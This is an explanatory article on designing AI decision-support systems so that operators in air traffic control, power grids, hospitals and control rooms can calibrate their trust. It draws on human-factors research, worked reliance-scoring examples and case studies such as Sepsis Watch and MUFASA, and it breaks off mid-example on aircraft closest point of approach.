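# User-centred design of trustworthy AI for operators

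## What does it mean for an operator to trust an AI system correctly?

An operator is a trained person who runs or supervises a technical system in real time and is responsible for the result. Air traffic controllers, reactor crews, grid dispatchers and ship's navigators are operators. They have worked with automation for decades, and they increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend or take actions for reasons the operator often has no time to examine. User-centred design of trustworthy AI means designing these systems around the people who must use them, so that operators can predict what a system will do and know when to rely on it. Most of its basic ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and developed in the 1980s and 1990s through work on autopilots, alarms and plant controllers.

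### The operator's work

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic and found them similar in character but different in their consequences. An event such as a fault or a delay forces the operator to choose from a very large number of possible actions, with little time, several parties to satisfy and conflicting goals. For instance, a grid engineer with an overloaded line uses experience, live and forecast data, and simulations, and mostly tries out remedies by hand.

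Written rules and colleagues constrain the choice. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report fieldwork in two UK air traffic operations rooms. Controllers there must keep every pair of aircraft a prescribed minimum distance or time apart. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and agrees on an aircraft's heading and flight level with the next sector's controller before handing it over. Failing to deliver the aircraft as agreed counts as bad controlling. Crews also share tips about their tools, and different crews use the same equipment in different ways.

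Serious errors are rare. When the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* in 1997, no two aircraft under positive control (a controller's direct instructions) had ever collided in the country's en route airspace, although some had come closer than the rules allow. An operator can therefore work for years without meeting a case in which a tool's advice would do serious harm, and so gets little practice at recognising one.

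### Advice and supervised action

Some AI systems only advise, and nothing happens until the operator accepts. Others act while the operator watches and steps in if necessary. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes the human as a gatekeeper "in the loop" in the first case and a supervisor "on the loop" in the second. The paper supports giving a system more autonomy only if people can still monitor it, interrupt it and take back control in time. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has a similar scale. Level 1 covers AI that assists a human, and Level 2 covers cooperation between human and AI, including systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the human may be remote or absent.

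The two arrangements fail differently. A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody accepts it, but a wrong action goes ahead unless somebody notices, so a supervisor's inattention has the same effect as consent. In practice, the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. A gatekeeper who approves everything unread has no more control than a supervisor who has stopped watching, and some systems change roles during a task. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes agents that take over when the operator is overloaded or too slow, then hand the initiative back.

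An AI system can also offer operators several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. GridOptions does this and gives evidence for and against each option. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

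Lee and See add two requirements beyond matching average trust to average reliability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system nearly as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is specific might rely on a planning tool in calm weather and doubt it in a storm. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield interviewed had developed this kind of trust through experience. One judged a tool "spot on" about 90% of the time and remembered the situations in which it had misled them. At least half the warnings from another controller's conflict detector were spurious, so that controller had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts to know what was real".

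Poorly calibrated trust leads operators to accept wrong advice (misuse) or reject correct advice (disuse). The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who use them more broadly for overreliance on automation and neglect of it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

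Disuse often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every real conflict and sounds falsely in only 1% of safe situations. If 10 situations in 10,000 are real conflicts, the alarm sounds about 110 times, but only 10 of those alarms signal real conflicts. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding reasonably to experience, but will some day ignore a real conflict.

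Automation bias is the habit of following automated advice without checking it enough. Misuse is the error that results when the advice is wrong. Competing tasks make the bias worse. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system caught almost all its failures, while people who had several other tasks, as most operators do, caught fewer. The pattern held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults.

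Some of this inattention is defensible, however, because checking takes time. An operator who verified every recommendation from a very reliable system would neglect other tasks. Lee and See cite the argument that a person who weighs the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure may be behaving optimally, even though some errors will get through. A single accepted error therefore doesn't prove that trust was badly calibrated.

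The distinction between misuse and disuse rules out greater trust as a design goal. If a change to the display makes operators more willing to accept all advice, disuse falls but misuse rises, and the overall result may be worse. Greater trust is also easy to produce. Lee and See report that pilots followed an aid's advice blindly more often when the aid included detailed pictures, even though the pictures gave no indication of whether the advice was sound. Their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes work better than a more capable one that its operators can't understand.

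### Situation awareness

To judge a recommendation, an operator needs a view of the situation that does not depend on it. Air traffic controllers call this view "the picture", and researchers call it situation awareness. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) applies the usual definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, to the controller's job at three levels.

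At Level 1, perception, the controller takes in each aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed, along with the weather and pilots' requests. At Level 2, comprehension, the controller combines these facts and interprets them in light of their goals, for example to see how a change to one flight affects another. At Level 3, projection, the controller anticipates that three aircraft will soon break the separation rules if they keep their present headings and altitudes, and works out which airspace will be free for rerouting them. A novice may perceive as much as an expert but understand less of it.

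Many errors arise above the first level of situation awareness. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis in which 14% of operational errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% involved using the displayed data inappropriately. They assign the latter group to comprehension and projection. They also describe a near collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller recognised the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, and did not follow it up or mention it to the relief controller. One pilot swerved at the last minute, injuring twenty-four people.

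A person can understand a situation and still choose badly, but an operator who doesn't understand it can only guess whether advice is right. Designers later used Endsley's levels of awareness as the basis for a three-level model of what an AI system should show about itself.

### Four design practices

Four practices aim to help operators reach calibrated trust. Designers involve users from the start, watching operators at work and letting them try and change early versions. They fit the system to existing procedures, so that it gives advice in the terms and order operators already use. They provide decision provenance, a record of the data, models, rules and people behind a recommendation. They also provide an outcome preview, which shows an action's predicted consequences before anyone carries it out.

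An invented example shows all four. On a stormy evening a transmission line trips, and the load on a neighbouring line climbs to 104% of its rating. An AI system recommends a switching operation at a substation. The recommendation appears on the network diagram, because dispatchers who tried an early mock-up said that nobody looks at a separate alert window during a storm. The recommendation uses the control room's names for the equipment and follows the steps of the written switching procedure. The dispatcher opens the record behind the recommendation and finds that the load forecast dates from noon, before the storm arrived. A preview of the operation shows the overloaded line falling to 91% and a third line rising to 97%. With a forecast that old, 97% leaves too little margin, so the dispatcher rejects the operation and asks for a new calculation.

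### How to score reliance

Experimenters can test whether such features work by counting how people respond to a system's advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students accepted or rejected a system's advice on which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects.

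In an invented example, a system makes 200 recommendations, 150 right and 50 wrong, which matches the 75% reliability in that experiment. Operator A accepts 140 of the right recommendations and 35 of the wrong ones, while Operator B accepts 130 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 150) | 140 | 130 | 150 |
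| Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Correct rejection rate | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Good decisions (of 200) | 155 | 165 | 150 |

Operator A has the higher hit rate, but makes only five more good decisions than blind acceptance of the AI's output would produce, while Operator B makes fifteen more.

Two further measures, from signal detection theory, separately assess how well an operator tells right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. These impressions form a bell curve centred on 0 for wrong advice, and a curve of the same width centred on a higher point, d′ (read "d-prime"), for right advice, measured in standard deviations. The operator accepts any recommendation whose impression is above a cut-off, k.

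The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Under the model's assumptions, z(hit rate) equals d′ − k, and z(false acceptance rate) equals −k, where the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Subtracting the second from the first removes the cut-off and leaves sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

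Bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates this is:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)] / 2

For operator A, z(93.3%) is 1.501 and z(70%) is 0.524, so d′ is about 0.98 and c is about −1.01. For operator B, z(86.7%) is 1.111 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.64 and c is about −0.29. A negative c means a bias towards acceptance, so both operators have this bias, but it is much stronger in A.

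Designers can use sensitivity to judge whether operators have what they need to recognise a bad recommendation. When sensitivity is low, operators need better evidence to inspect, or training in where the system fails. Bias is operators' tendency to accept or reject recommendations when they are unsure, and warnings or incentives may shift it.

Confusing the two can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a designer sees A's 35 accepted errors and urges A to be more sceptical, and A becomes as cautious as B but no better at spotting errors. Under the same model, A's correct rejection rate rises to about 58%, but the hit rate falls to about 78%. Good decisions drop to about 146, fewer than if A had accepted everything.

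How much an operator should rely on an AI system depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose operator A rejects 10 correct recommendations and accepts 35 wrong ones, while operator B rejects 20 correct ones and accepts 15 wrong ones. A's record is better only if rejecting a correct recommendation does more than twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

The scores have limitations. Because z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* counted half a case as having gone the other way. With this correction, the operator who accepts everything gets a d′ of about 0.39, despite not distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones. A reliable system also makes few errors to score. If only 5 of 200 recommendations were wrong, one decision would change the correct rejection rate by 20 percentage points.

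A trust questionnaire would be much easier to administer, but it measures attitude, and Lee and See give several reasons why behaviour can differ from attitude. Operators who trust a system may not have time to engage it, or may have more confidence in themselves. A trust rating also combines the readiness to accept right advice with the readiness to accept wrong advice, which the two rates measure separately. In the 2024 experiment, a more informative display raised trust ratings without changing the correct rejection rate. Questionnaires about people's general disposition can also mislead. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the supposedly more vigilant low scorers detected 18.7%.

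## How do designers find out what operators need?

The international standard ISO 9241-210 describes human-centred design as a cycle of four activities. The team first studies the context of use, which covers the users, their goals, their equipment and their surroundings. It then turns what it learns into requirements, produces a design to meet them, and evaluates the design, usually by having users try it. If the team finds a fault, it goes back to the activity that caused it and works forward again.

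A requirement has to be specific enough for a design to fail it. Evaluators can't test "The display should be clear", but they can test "A dispatcher can find the age of the load forecast within five seconds, without leaving the network diagram", which a first mock-up may well fail. But a team that has misunderstood the work can write equally precise requirements that are wrong, so a lot depends on how it studies the work, which the standard leaves up to the team.

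### What a plain interview misses

Interviews are cheap, and in secretive organisations they may be the only method available. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh et al., 2025) reports interviews with twelve criminal investigators at a UK agency about a planned AI system for analysing large amounts of often distressing material. The agency allowed no recordings, so the researchers took notes. Two of them independently extracted requirements from the notes, and 827 remained after they removed duplicates and out-of-scope items.

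The investigators wanted speed, but one preferred to wait longer for a more accurate answer. They asked for a summary of the reasons behind each output and a confidence score, and one wanted the tool to indicate when its output was uncertain. They still expected to assess material that the AI might misread, update its categories when crime or government guidance changed, check its output, and make some decisions by hand. When the interviewers asked which quality mattered most, two people named ease of use.

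Some of these answers are hard to turn into a design. One investigator defined accuracy as understanding context "like a human can", but a developer cannot tell from this what context a human uses. Wishes can also conflict. One investigator complained that an existing tool produced many false positives, yet the team trained several models for each category so that the system would not miss a crime. If a flag from any one model alerts an investigator, false positives will rise.

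Observation reveals things that operators do but don't think worth mentioning, such as phoning a colleague before a routine step or silencing an alarm by reflex. However, an observer can't see the doubt that prompted the phone call.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the goals, cues and judgements behind visible actions. In one version, the analyst starts from an operator's goal, breaks it down into the decisions it requires, and asks what information each decision needs. Endsley and Rodgers compiled their list of controllers' information requirements this way. The method can reveal that a decision depends on several facts that no single screen displays together. Operators rarely report this because they have learned to combine the facts in their heads.

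Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, who made good decisions quickly but had trouble explaining them. The interviewer asks the operator for one real incident that tested their skill and goes through it with them several times. The first pass gives the story, and the second gives a timeline of the points where a decision could have gone another way. The interviewer then asks what the operator noticed at each point, what they expected to happen, what else they considered, and what a novice would have missed. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection but could not say how. The interviews revealed warning signs that the medical literature of the time did not list. The method relies on memory, which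 hindsight distorts, and it favours dramatic incidents over the ordinary shifts that observation captures.

### People other than the operator

Operators cannot speak for everyone involved. Supervisors decide how many people are on shift and what counts as good work. Maintainers know which data feeds fail and how often. Regulators can forbid a design, so it helps to consult them before building it. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system at Duke University in North Carolina, worked with regulatory officials to ensure the tool qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The team also built two web pages for maintainers, one to monitor the connections to patient records and one to track the model's inputs and outputs.

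Designers can most easily overlook the people affected by the decisions. In the police project, data protection officers must approve the data, but all the interviewees were investigators. A police force would struggle to include suspects in a design workshop, but it could consult defence lawyers or victims' groups, who would probably see the harm of a false positive differently.

### Sepsis Watch

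Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often recognise late. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to detect it earlier, which frontline clinicians at Duke proposed in October 2015. A previous alert system had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes. The clinical leaders also found that patients often received individual items of the recommended treatment but missed the follow-ups due at three and six hours. Better prediction would not have fixed the missed follow-ups, so the new tool also had to track treatment.

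Clinicians made many of the design decisions. They chose the thresholds and time windows that define sepsis in the software. Because emergency staff were tired of alarms, the clinicians sent the alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who would phone the emergency physician. They agreed that one nurse could handle four high-risk alerts an hour, and the team set the model's threshold with that limit in mind. Clinical leaders also accepted less interpretability in return for a higher share of correct alerts. Sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them, so they saw little use in knowing why the model had flagged a patient. The police investigators, by contrast, wanted reasons for everything because they must justify decisions about particular people.

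The system ran silently on live data for three months while clinical leaders checked its output, including 50 high-risk cases. It went live on 5 November 2018, and the team soon found mistakes. The nurses had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, so the team had them call the bedside nurse directly. The nurses were also keeping notes on a paper form alongside the tablet. A second version, released in January 2019, let them comment on every patient and showed which treatments a doctor had ordered as well as which were complete. It also removed a "snooze" function that had hidden patients from the list for 12 hours.

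Duke's workflow called for nurses to phone physicians but made no provision for physicians who resented the calls. Royer's (2020) summary of the study *Repairing Innovation* points out that these calls reversed the usual hierarchy. In the study, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts to make the arrangement work "repair work" and argue that institutions tend to hide and undervalue it. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, nurses timed their calls to suit physicians' schedules and discussed several patients at once to avoid repeated interruptions, and this effort took a toll on their well-being. Duke had anticipated part of this, and its team spent nearly a dozen hours a week in the four weeks before launch building relationships between nurses and physicians. Rapid response nurses had also helped design the tool for two years, but much of this repair work became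 visible only when they had to do it.

Interviews for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* also found that gaps in staff's knowledge of the model were one barrier to using it. The project team had presented Sepsis Watch as a "tool" and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications. That may have reassured physicians about their authority, but people who don't know that a system learned its rules from past patients have less reason to ask which patients it might get wrong.

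Reports of Sepsis Watch's results are favourable but hard to compare. *Duke Institute for Health Innovation's Sepsis Watch™*, an account by one of the project's leaders, reports that compliance with the three-hour treatment bundle during the six-month pilot was twice the average of the previous two years. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* gives preliminary figures of 28% before launch and 63% after. Yet Sendak and colleagues report that in the six months from March 2018, 51% of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. The 28% and 51% baselines evidently count different things, and the size of the improvement depends on which is used. HIMSS, a health technology organisation, credits the programme with a 31% fall in sepsis mortality, but gives no method and makes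 the claim on a page promoting its own hospital certification model.

Even a reliable before-and-after figure would not isolate the effect of involving clinicians, because the model, the people receiving alerts, the training and the weekly compliance reports all changed together. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, later tested the model at another health system's emergency departments. They examined how well it predicts sepsis in new patients, not whether the nurses' workflow improves care.

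### From professional standards to interface features

Some professions have written standards for good work, and designers can take requirements from them. The standards for US intelligence analysts include describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives. A group sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security turned these standards into the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which rates an AI system on nine criteria from "poor" to "excellent". *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a design method built around the scorecard.

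The method follows much the same cycle as the ISO standard. Designers and stakeholders choose a task that AI might help with, decide what the system must do, and set a target rating for each criterion. The designers then invent features to reach the targets, combine them into mock-ups, and ask outsiders to rate the mock-ups. After revising the design, they build a working prototype, have prospective operators use it on realistic tasks, and decide whether to revise again or finish the system.

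Cohen and colleagues tried the method on READIT, a tool that summarises large collections of text for analysts. For the sourcing criterion, they put the original text next to its summary and added information about the data. For uncertainty, they added an alert that suggested a new summary when the data looked unreliable. They designed a "High-MAST" version with as many such features as they could justify, and a "Low-MAST" version with only what the task required, which they expected to score only "fair".

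The first READIT monitored social media. Forty-three people recruited online watched a walk-through of one of two versions, and those who saw the High-MAST version rated it significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria and trusted it more. The design had met its targets, but stakeholders and pilot participants did not think it could become a credible prototype for real analysts, and the team had no suitable dataset for it. The designers therefore switched the task to searching thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. Experts had approved the original task at the outset, so early consultation had not revealed that it was unworkable.

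Twenty-three Homeland Security analysts then used a working prototype of the second READIT. The High-MAST group again gave higher ratings on eight criteria. On the trust questionnaires, the significant difference was in "purpose", the analysts' understanding of why the system exists. The High-MAST group took about ten minutes longer on average, and usability ratings did not differ significantly. Cohen and colleagues caution that higher scorecard and trust ratings don't necessarily mean better performance on the task.

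The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because the designers built one version to score well on the scorecard and the other to score poorly. A difference in scores therefore mainly confirms that users noticed the features. The exception in both experiments was customer relevance, the criterion closest to whether the tool meets its users' needs. Extra time spent reading sources could be worthwhile if it helped analysts catch errors, but trust ratings don't measure whether it did.

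### Eight tutors over three months

Most studies of this kind last an hour or two, which is too short for participants to get bored. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on what the assistant should have done differently. The tutors read logs afterwards, so they were not real-time operators, but they had the supervisor's job of spotting bad behaviour among mostly acceptable output. One researcher sat in on their weekly meetings, and the research team ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

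At the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors called the work boring and repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments affected the assistant, and they weren't sure what it was supposed to do. In week nine the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, and message students. They also received comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' earlier complaints, mainly to make it explain less and give away less in its hints.

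The filter and the sharing page were the most popular. After the changes, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other's rating stayed the same. The tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. They also found unplanned uses for some features. One tutor used the student messages to correct the assistant, and another saved conversations to discuss with colleagues. The study involved eight people, about three weeks of use and no comparison group, so it can show what bothered these tutors but not how much each change helped.

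Interface design could not solve one of the problems. Tutors noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that a screen can display such a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but that somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Otherwise, each reviewer has to make that decision again for every conversation.

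### Does early involvement produce better systems?

None of these projects compared a system built with its users against the same system built without them. Both versions of READIT came from the same team and the same process. The tutors served as their own comparison, at a busier time of the semester. In a proper test, two teams would build the same tool from the same data, but only one team would have access to operators. The test would then measure how well operators told good advice from bad with each tool. Few organisations would fund two such builds, since Sepsis Watch alone took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting trainees.

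Comparisons between different products don't fill the gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined a vendor's model that hundreds of US hospitals use, and found a low share of correct alerts and a heavy alert burden across 227,091 hospital stays. These results can't be fairly compared with Duke's limit of four alerts an hour, because the two systems differ in their data, patients and definition of sepsis. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a warning system that detects deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. In a trial with more than 60,000 patients, it reduced the risk of death by over 35%. This is good evidence that nurses' knowledge is valuable as data. However, the control group received usual care, so the trial doesn't show how the system compares with a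 rival tool designed without nurses.

The main reason to involve users is therefore the faults they found. At Duke, these included messages that went to the wrong nurse and a function that hid patients. Developers working alone might have caught some of them, and testing with users at the end would have caught others, but mistakes about who receives the alerts or what the tool is for take a lot of work to fix that late.

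Sceptics object that users ask for what they already know. The police investigators mostly wanted faster and more accurate versions of familiar things, and one had never seen an automated tool as effective as manual analysis. The usual reply is that designers should study the work and let people react to something concrete instead of asking for a list of features. The tutors' experience supports this. They raised contact with colleagues as a need only at the second workshop, after trying the sharing page, although they had already been sharing conversations privately. Their ratings of how connected the work made them feel mostly stayed level or fell after the change, perhaps because they had begun to notice what was missing. Trying things out does not make users agree, though. Air traffic controllers, for example, prefer different solutions to the same conflict.

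Operators' preferences can also differ from what helps them perform well, as may have happened with READIT, so there is reason to measure both. Operators can judge whether a tool fits their shift, but they are poor at estimating how often they wrongly accept its advice. Designers need hit and correct rejection rates to measure that, and a safety-critical system also needs formal validation.

Consultation can also be a formality, and one way to check is to ask what the users were able to change. At Duke, rapid response nurses and emergency physicians sat on the committee that approved changes to the tool. In the police project, the system's functions were already fixed and time was short, so the researchers discarded requests that fell outside the agreed scope. Any project needs limits, but if managers set them before anyone has spoken to the users, those limits may exclude the most important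 requests. The tutors' comments changed the assistant once in three months, and at the end one tutor was still asking whether anyone would take the reviews into account.

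## Should an AI system solve problems the way its operators do?

A design team that has studied operators closely knows how they talk, which steps they follow and how they tend to solve problems. It then has to decide how far the new system should do the same. Copying operators' language is easy and rarely does harm, but it is less clear that the system should copy their solutions, because organisations buy such systems partly in the hope of better ones.

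Much of the evidence comes from air traffic control, where this choice has not yet been made. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do about them, although researchers have worked on automating the task for more than five decades. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, blames the failure of several earlier projects on controllers' reluctance to accept the software's advice. The software typically looked for the shortest route, while controllers wanted robust solutions that took little effort.

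### Vocabulary, procedure and strategy

A system fits its operators' vocabulary when it uses their terms and units. A program might calculate that an aircraft should turn by 0.26 radians, but a controller tells the pilot to turn right 15 degrees, so the system should phrase its advice that way too. Displays should also fit their operators. Westin describes a prototype display, the solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict. After controllers commented on it, the designers moved it from a separate window onto the radar picture. They also limited it to conflicts within the next eight minutes and to headings at the aircraft's current speed, since airliners at cruising altitude have little room to speed up or slow down.

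A system's advice fits with procedures when it suits the steps operators follow and their obligations to colleagues. Suppose a controller has agreed to hand an aircraft to the next sector at 35,000 feet. If a program resolves a conflict with another aircraft by sending the first one down to 33,000 feet just before the boundary, it keeps the two apart but breaks the agreement, which the controller then has to renegotiate.

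Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, who study automation in air traffic control, call fit of strategy "strategic conformance", meaning the degree to which a system's solution appears to match the one the operator would have chosen. If two aircraft, A and B, are on course to collide at a right angle, the controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B in front of A, or turn both slightly. Many controllers like to put one aircraft behind the other because they can then stop watching the pair. Others turn both, which splits the detour between them. An optimising program could pick any of the four, depending on how its designers weighted distance, fuel and other goals.

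The word "appears" matters in the definition because a program can choose the turn a controller would prefer, but for different reasons. A controller who sees a familiar solution will probably assume the program reached it by familiar reasoning. That assumption is harmless until the program's criteria lead to a solution the controller would not choose.

### Paper procedures in an alarm flood

New technology can disturb established procedures even when it's meant to support them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. Group 1 had paper procedures and an unfiltered alarm system. Group 2 had the same procedures, but the system filtered out non-critical alarms. Group 3 had filtered alarms and read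 the procedures on screen. Group 4 had the same support as Group 3, plus an AI system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure for the situation.

Each participant dealt with three faults. Nearly everyone managed the easiest, a failure of automatic pressure control in a tank. The second was a failed nitrogen supply with a slow backup. In the hardest, temperature control failed in the heat recovery section, many alarms went off, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute. Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success using a statistical model and data from 87 participants.

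| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support | Success, second fault | Success, hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfiltered | Paper | No | 69% | 22% |
| 2 | Filtered | Paper | No | 87% | 52% |
| 3 | Filtered | On screen | No | 86% | 36% |
| 4 | Filtered | On screen | Yes | 91% | 31% |

The AI system clearly helped people react and recover faster during the two easier faults. In the alarm flood, Group 2 did best, and Amazu and colleagues suggest that the familiarity and simplicity of paper may have been an advantage.

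The advantage of filtered alarms over unfiltered ones is fairly secure, because Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 in the hardest scenario (p = 0.034). The advantage of paper over screens is not secure, because if the two were equally good, a difference in errors at least as large as the one between Groups 2 and 3 would occur more than half the time (p = 0.555). In groups this small, the difference between 52% and 36% is three or four people. The difference between Groups 3 and 4 was not significant either.

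A second model in the same paper reverses the order, with success rates of 31%, 38%, 43% and 45% for Groups 1 to 4 in the hardest scenario. But this model appears to treat the group number as a quantity, which builds in a steady trend from one group to the next, so its ranking is weak evidence too.

Familiarity is also an odd explanation for a result from students, since few of them can have spent years following paper procedures in a control room. A crew that has drilled with paper for twenty years might see a larger drop in performance after switching to a screen, or at least need longer to adjust. Testing this would require experienced crews with enough practice on the new procedures to tell whether any problems came from the design or from unfamiliarity.

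### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Strategic conformance is hard to test because it requires software that solves conflicts as a particular controller would. MUFASA, a European research project, tested it without such software. Westin reports that sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. The researchers showed each traffic scenario four times, rotating it and renaming the exit points so that the controllers would not recognise it.

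Two weeks later, the same controllers faced the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed each controller's own solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each proposal. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

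They accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues', and responded about a second faster to their own. So they did prefer advice that resembled their own work. But they also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (The project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives a slightly lower count of 61.)

Because all the advice was safe, the experiment measured only the hit rate. It could not show whether controllers become worse at rejecting wrong advice when that advice looks like their own work. One result suggests they might. Controllers accepted 75% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic, a difference about as large as the effect of conformance. Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate what they accepted. Controllers also accepted familiar solutions faster, perhaps because those solutions were easier to check, or because controllers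 checked them less.

Controllers who turn down their own solutions might distrust machines, dislike advice from anyone, or solve the same conflict differently on different days. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these explanations with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

In a test for distrust of machines, five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the test could reveal little about either source. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. On questionnaires, the controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same in both conditions. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals (78%) that matched their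 own style and 12 of 18 (67%) that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the study of consistency, all fourteen controllers resolved the same right-angle conflict four times. Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Yet only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers therefore look more consistent when their solutions are described in less detail. A replay of one particular turn might not capture a controller's usual approach, which could explain some of the rejections in MUFASA.

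A controller's style also depends partly on the display. Westin reports that trainees used speed changes more often when a fuller version of the solution space diagram showed how speed affected the conflict. A system that copies how people worked with the old display may preserve habits they would drop with a better one.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, a later European project, set out to build the software that MUFASA had only imitated. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe its experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving eighteen in Italy and fourteen in Sweden.

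Much of the experiment turned on the closest point of approach, the smallest distance that two aircraft will reach if they hold their courses and speeds. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v its velocity relative to A. The aircraft are closest at time

t* = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them is then |r + v t*|. A positive t* means that they have yet to reach this point.

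Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude each fly 8 nautical miles a minute on tracks that cross at a right angle. A is 40 miles west of the crossing, flying east, and B is 40 miles south of it, flying north. They will reach the crossing together, so the distance between them at their closest point of approach is zero. If B starts 48 miles south instead, its position relative to A is r = (40, −48) and its relative velocity is v = (−8, 8), so the aircraft are closest after 5.5 minutes, at a distance of 5.7 miles. That is just above the 5 miles controllers must normally keep between aircraft at similar altitudes in this kind of airspace. Many controllers want more room than the minimum, and they differ in how much.

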